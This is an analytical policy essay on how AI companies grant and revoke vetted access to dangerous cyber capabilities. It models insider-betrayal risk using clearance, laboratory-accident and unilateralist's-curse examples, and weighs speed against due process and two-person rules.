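An AI company normally runs its model on servers it controls or rents, so it can refuse the next request without having to retrieve a laptop. This gives it a large advantage over the contractor that employed the Akhters.

Anthropic reserves the right to "review, narrow, or withdraw" access to its verification programme at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove a firm that uses the programme to serve customers without getting separate approval. Narrowing access lets Anthropic respond to uncertain signs of a violation without shutting a defender out completely.

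Withdrawing a customer's access everywhere still takes some care, because its Claude account and developer console account count as separate organisations, each with its own approval, and it may also have linked several cloud accounts. Anthropic may also not know when an employee leaves a customer's security team, in which case the customer has to remove the person. The Akhters' employer cut off one brother's access but not the other's.

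API keys that expire within seven days limit the damage from such an oversight, because a key that nobody remembered to cancel could otherwise keep working for years. But seven days is too long to stop someone who acts as fast as Muneeb Akhter, who needed less than an hour. Anthropic requires customers in the two upper tiers to turn these keys off altogether.

Organisations in the upper tiers lose access automatically if they exceed their seat limit. This is fast because it needs no human judgement, but it doesn't depend on whether any user is dangerous. An administrator who adds one colleague too many could interrupt the work of 75 honest testers, while a harmful user in an organisation within its limit would keep access.

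OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This figure applies to OpenAI's own computing jobs, so it isn't evidence of how quickly the company can cut off a customer. Speed would matter most for a defensive AI system, which can act much faster than a person.

The 35-second halt begins only when someone gives the order. If someone had given it at the end of the 13 days between the first alert and the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials, the halt itself would have been about 0.003% of the total delay. At his pace, Muneeb Akhter could have deleted one more database in 35 seconds. OpenAI therefore probably has more to gain now from noticing and judging problems sooner than from shortening the halt.

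### What the holder keeps

Revoking access prevents new use of a capability but does not undo what the holder has already learned, copied or built. Other people can sometimes make those things less useful.

| What the holder keeps | Why a cut-off doesn't remove it | What can still reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, such as a method for breaking a type of encryption | Nobody can make a person forget it | Replacing whatever the method attacks |
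| Software flaws already found | The holder can write them down or sell them | Repairing the flaws and installing the patches |
| Attack tools already built | They run without the AI model that helped to write them | Patching the flaws they use, or taking down the servers they rely on |
| Downloaded model weights | The holder can run and copy the model on private computers | Very little, apart from stronger defences against what the model can do |
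| Stolen passwords and files | Copies may exist in several places | Changing the passwords and warning the people affected |

Brian Orr kept data about a military satellite network and sold it after the Air Force withdrew his access. A vetted defender who spends a year finding flaws for a client could likewise keep what they found and sell it after losing access on the last day.

An AI company that removes a harmful user should also review the user's past requests. If it has kept the user's data, it can search for the flaws the model found and warn the people who maintain the software. If they release a patch, the user can no longer exploit those flaws on any machine that installs it. This is a strong reason to require members to let the company retain their data.

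The look-back is limited because a user can take a partial answer from the model and finish the attack elsewhere, and a company can't warn anyone about a victim it can't identify. Model weights have no equivalent of a patch. A company that gives a government its own copy of a model should assume it will never get that copy back, whatever the contract says about termination.

### Cutting off the wrong person

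Faster revocation also means acting on weaker evidence. In security, innocent work often looks suspicious, so some honest people will lose access.

When OpenAI found the technical fault in its identity checks, for example, it removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked the owners to apply again. Some of the owners may have been impostors, but any honest researcher among them would have lost access because of OpenAI's mistake. Disputes over alleged misuse are harder to judge from outside. The researcher may not know what triggered the ban, and explaining it in detail could help real attackers avoid detection.

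The routes for challenging a decision look weak. Rejected applicants can reapply to Anthropic's programme, but applying again to the same company without knowing what went wrong is a poor substitute for an appeal. It is unclear whether members can get an independent review if Anthropic withdraws their access. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed identity check.

Other fields differ greatly in how much protection they give. The US Supreme Court decided in *Egan* that an outside board could not review the merits of a security clearance denial. Many dismissed police officers, by contrast, can appeal to an arbitrator. Florida employed an average of about 1,100 previously fired officers, or about 1,500 counting those whose own agency took them back. Grunwald and Rappaport think arbitrators ordered many of these returns. That shows outside review can reverse many firings, but not how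 many of those firings were wrong.

#### Speed or due process

The case for revoking access quickly is strongest when harm is growing fast. A company that first gives notice, holds a hearing and waits for a reply would give someone like Muneeb Akhter all the time he needed to do harm. Notice also lets a harmful user download results and delete evidence.

Supporters of due process can point out that the company may be wrong, or may want to shut out a competitor. An unfair removal might also create the kind of grievance that sometimes precedes betrayal. Defenders who expect any admission to end their access will be less willing to report a stolen password or a mistake, which makes the next problem harder to notice.

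The costs of a temporary suspension can be compared directly. Let *q* be the chance that a flagged holder is really harmful, *d* the daily harm that a suspension would prevent, and *c* the daily cost of suspending an honest holder. Suspension is worthwhile if:

*q* × *d* > (1 − *q*) × *c*

Suppose that suspending an honest holder costs $1,000 a day. If one flagged holder in ten is harmful, suspension makes sense when a harmful holder would do more than $9,000 of damage a day. If only one in 200 is harmful, as in the polygraph example with the suspicious threshold, the damage would have to exceed $199,000 a day. Suspending an honest holder could cost far more than $1,000 a day, for example if an incident responder lost access during an attack.

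Speed and fairness conflict less if the company treats suspension and permanent removal differently. It could suspend or narrow access immediately on fairly weak evidence, then give the holder a reason and have someone who wasn't involved review the case within a day or two. Permanent removal would require stronger evidence. A warning to other companies would require stronger evidence still, because a mistaken entry on a shared list could affect a researcher for years, while a mistaken suspension may interrupt their work for two days.

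The reviewers would need enough staff to meet the deadline. Otherwise, temporary suspensions could last as long as the cases in Washington's backlog, and the delay would harm honest holders.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish how many members it removes from its trusted access programme, or how many it later reinstates. Useful figures would include how long access continued after the first sign of misuse and what share of appeals succeeded. The companies could publish both without revealing how they detect misuse.

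## How many holders a dangerous capability can have

Revoking access can't undo what a holder has already learned or released, so it matters how many people get access in the first place. The acceptable number depends on how much damage one of them could do.

Suppose 5,000 vetted defenders have access to a dangerous capability for three years, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning harmful in any year. On average, there will be 1.5 betrayals. If each one costs a client $50,000, the expected loss is $75,000, which a programme could insure against. But if the capability is a secret method for breaking a common type of encryption, the first holder who publishes it does nearly all the damage. The average number of betrayals then matters much less than the chance of at least one.

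### The chance that anyone turns

Call the number of holders *N*, the years of access *T*, and each holder's yearly chance of turning harmful *p*.

1. The chance that one holder gets through one year without causing harm is 1 − *p*.
2. All the holders together have *N* × *T* person-years of access. If their risks are independent, the chance that every one of those years passes without harm is (1 − *p*)^(*NT*).
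3. The chance of at least one betrayal is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*NT*).

If *p* is 1 in 10,000 a year and access lasts three years, the chance that at least one of 50 holders turns harmful is 1 − 0.9999^150, or about 1.5%. With 5,000 holders, it is about 78%. This value of *p* is only illustrative, though it falls between the recorded rates for American clearance holders and Texas handgun licence holders. The table shows the results if *p* is ten times higher or lower.

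| Holders, each with three years of access | *p* = 1 in 100,000 | *p* = 1 in 10,000 | *p* = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.15% | 1.5% | 14% |
| 500 | 1.5% | 14% | 78% |
| 5,000 | 14% | 78% | Over 99.99% |

A tenfold error in *p* has the same effect as a tenfold change in the number of holders. Someone who would accept a 1% chance of betrayal over three years could admit 335 people at the lower rate, 33 at the middle rate and 3 at the higher rate.

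The risk depends on how long people keep access as much as on how many people have it. Fifty people who keep access for 30 years are as risky as 500 who keep it for three. The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly says in Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations* (2017) that an insider threat is unlikely on any given day but likely over a long enough period.

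For a secret, *p* should also include carelessness. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses much the same formula to estimate how long a conspiracy could stay hidden, and it counts accidental leaks as well as deliberate ones.

### What laboratory accidents add

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens count both the people with access and the incidents, so we can calculate a rate per person. These incidents are accidents rather than betrayals, but the same calculation applies to both. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, 10,639 US workers had approval to handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins in 2010. From 2004 to 2010, laboratories reported 11 infections among staff. If the workforce stayed about the same size, that is roughly 1.5 infections per 10,000 person-years. None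 of the 11 people died or infected anyone else.

A similar rate would be much more alarming for a virus that spreads easily through the air. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) assumed two infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection. In simple models, an infected worker has a 5% to 60% chance of starting an outbreak, so the ten laboratories together would have roughly a 1% to 11% chance of causing one.

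A laboratory can lower the chance of an outbreak by testing its workers routinely, without employing fewer of them. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulated what happens after one worker catches a virus like the original strain of COVID-19. Without routine testing, an outbreak of at least 50 cases followed 42% of the time. Weekly tests cut that to 20–30%, depending on the test's accuracy and how quickly the laboratory isolated the worker. Testing would do less to stop a worker who meant to cause an outbreak, because they could avoid the test.

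The laboratory figures also show how uncertain *p* can be. Klotz (2019) estimated the chance that at least one of 14 institutions making airborne-transmissible bird flu would release it into the community within five years. The estimate was 16% to 21% using federal data on dangerous pathogens, and 68% to 87% using incident reports from the National Institutes of Health. Both cover the same number of institutions and years, so they differ only in the yearly rate per institution, which works out at about 0.3% for the first and 1.6% to 2.9% for the second. Undark reports that Klotz now considers an earlier estimate, from 2012, out of date. If experts can't agree on the rate for a small group of known laboratories, an AI company shouldn't expect to know it precisely for a new group of users.

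### When holders turn together

The formula also assumes that holders turn harmful independently, but many people can fail for the same reason, as copies of an AI model can. Dishonest executives can corrupt a whole team, a new government can change what an agency does, and a flaw in an identity check can admit many impostors at once.

Suppose the 5,000 holders work at 100 companies with 50 holders each, and everyone at a company turns harmful together or not at all. On average, 1.5 holders still turn harmful over three years, but the chance that any do falls from 78% to 3%, because there are now only 100 independent risks. When it happens, 50 people turn together. This is better for protecting a secret that one person could leak, but worse if the damage grows with the number of attackers or if the company relies on colleagues to catch each other.

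A shared cause can also add to the risks from individual holders. Suppose every holder uses the same login system, and there is a 1% chance each year that thieves break into it. This creates a 3% risk over three years, however few holders there are. Cutting the number of holders from 50 to five would only reduce the total risk from about 4.4% to 3.1%. At that point, fixing the login system would make more sense than removing more people.

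### A few powerful actors or many weak ones

Programmes with thousands of members rely partly on most members being unable to cause a catastrophe even if they tried. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) examines when that is a safe assumption for biological attacks. In its model, an actor who intends to cause a biological event must complete a series of steps to do so. More powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but there are far fewer of them.

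The chances of success at each step multiply, so a long series of steps filters out weak actors. The invented example below has 10,000 weak actors with a 10% chance at each step and 10 powerful ones with a 90% chance, and it assumes that they all try.

| Steps needed | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

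Sandberg and Nelson found that if an attack occurred, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though there are many more weak actors. As the number of steps an attack requires falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest step has the most influence on who succeeds.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that finding out how a new organism would spread in the real world is far harder than the other steps. He thinks only a well-resourced group that meant to do harm could manage it, and that AI wouldn't remove the obstacle because the missing information has to come from the environment. He therefore prefers intelligence gathering to restricting large numbers of people. Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, but their main result also points to powerful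 actors. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* takes the opposite view, that most of the risk comes from the many poorly resourced groups that would cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available.

The disagreement is largely about whether technology will make the hardest step easy. Montague's reassurance doesn't apply well to hacking, because an attacker can often test an exploit privately on a copy of the target's software. But the logic of multiplying steps still applies, since a model that only finds flaws leaves its user to write the attack, get into the network and profit from it. If a model can do all of that from one instruction, many more of its holders become dangerous, so fewer people should have it.

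### Well-meaning holders can cause harm too

Adding holders also adds people who might honestly misjudge what is safe. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a group whose members all want to do good and can each take some action alone. If the action is harmful, the member who most overestimates its value may go ahead even though everyone else thinks it is a bad idea. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin thought a few would do little harm and imported them, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

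In the model, each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly judge the action worthwhile about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. The formula is the same as for betrayal, except that *p* is now the chance of an honest mistake in a single decision.

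Vetting for loyalty wouldn't stop a defender from publishing an unrepaired flaw in the belief that publicity will force the software's maker to act. Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing information, deferring to a group or institution, or acting alone only when the benefits look unusually large. In one version of their model with four people, each should act only if the benefit appears at least as large as the typical error in their estimates.

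*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people who know they are fallible will allow for the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues accept that ideally rational people would, but doubt that real people can do the calculation. Another objection is that dissenters are sometimes right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support a general rule of conforming.

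Requiring everyone to agree can also block good actions. If the true value is +1 instead, one person correctly approves the action 84% of the time, but five people all approve it only 42% of the time. A rule that lets anyone veto the disclosure of a flaw could therefore leave the public exposed to it for longer.

### When another holder is worth adding

Admitting fewer people reduces protection as well as risk. Let *b* be the value of the protection that one more holder adds each year, *H* the harm a betrayal would cause, and *A* the part of that harm that attackers could have caused anyway. Access is worthwhile if:

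*b* > *p* × (*H* − *A*)

As in the earlier comparison of betrayals with prevented losses, we should count only the benefits and risks that access adds. Lipsitch and Galvani apply this standard to risky virus research, following the Nuremberg Code's rule that an experiment should produce benefits that people can't get by other means. They argue that safer methods would do more for vaccines and for spotting dangerous strains. For risks, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, recommend considering how much a piece of new information would help bad actors as well as good ones.

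Some holders protect far more people than others, so a company should admit those first. Suppose the first holder adds $10 million of protection a year, the second adds half that, the third adds a third, and so on. If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and a betrayal would do $1 billion of extra harm, each holder's expected harm is $100,000 a year, and the company should stop at 100 holders. If the extra harm is $10 billion, it should stop at 10. But if attackers could already do nine-tenths of the original $1 billion of harm, the limit rises to 1,000. Much of the disagreement between supporters of open access and supporters of withholding is about the size of *A*.

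The condition assumes that each betrayal adds the same amount of harm. For a secret that one leak would destroy, each new holder matters less as the group grows, because someone else is more likely to leak it first. Over three years at the illustrative rate, the 51st holder adds about 0.03 percentage points to the chance of a leak, while the 5,001st adds less than 0.01. Restricting access is therefore more useful before thousands of people know the secret than after. If the damage would be irreparable, it may also be wiser to set a maximum chance of betrayal than to balance average gains and losses that depend on a very uncertain *p*.

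### Getting the same protection with less risk

A two-person rule can greatly reduce the risk. If 1,000 defenders each work alone for three years at the illustrative rate, there is a 26% chance that at least one turns harmful. If they work in 500 fixed pairs and neither partner can act alone, the chance that both members of at least one pair turn harmful is about 1 in 22,000. That figure is too optimistic, since it assumes that partners are independent and always attentive. But even if one in a hundred defenders who turned harmful recruited or deceived their partner, the risk would be only about 0.3%.

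*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) reports that two-person rules are routine in handling nuclear weapons, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. Their use shows that such rules are practical, but not how much betrayal they prevent.

Bunn was replying to Sagan (2004), who argued in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards can make a nuclear site less secure. Each new guard might be an insider, and guards may make less effort when they expect others to do the work. The concern about insiders is reasonable, since Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. But Bunn pointed out that a very small team may not have enough people for a two-person rule. The safest number of holders may therefore be larger than the minimum needed to do the work.

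An AI company could require a second member of a customer's team to approve any attack on a live system, but this wouldn't stop someone from using a finished exploit elsewhere.

Splitting a capability means no holder gets all of it. Laboratories can already do this for some research. Lipsitch and Galvani describe how experiments on single viral proteins, or on viruses that can't reproduce, answer many questions without creating a dangerous virus. They accept that fully understanding how flu spreads between people will eventually require work with whole viruses, so splitting gives up some knowledge. Splitting also works only if the missing part is hard to get elsewhere. A model that finds flaws but refuses to write attacks offers less protection if a public model can write those attacks.

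The remaining option is for a few holders to run tests as a service for everyone else, as in the strictest differential access schemes. With 50 testers instead of 5,000 direct users, the chance of a betrayal over three years falls from 78% to 1.5%. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first betrayal would cost $100 billion and that direct access would save each of 5,000 organisations $5 million a year. Over three years, direct access would prevent $75 billion of losses but create about $78 billion of expected harm. A service half as useful would prevent $37.5 billion of losses and create about $1.5 billion of expected harm.

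This comparison assumes that a tester could do no more damage than an ordinary user, which makes the service look better than it is. A tester who attacks a hundred clients' systems learns the weaknesses of all of them, much as Angelo Martino learned what several ransomware victims could afford to pay. Clients may also be reluctant to let testers in, especially if a government runs the service and might keep the flaws secret for its own use. Realistic tests are expensive to set up, so the organisations that most need them may be unable to pay.
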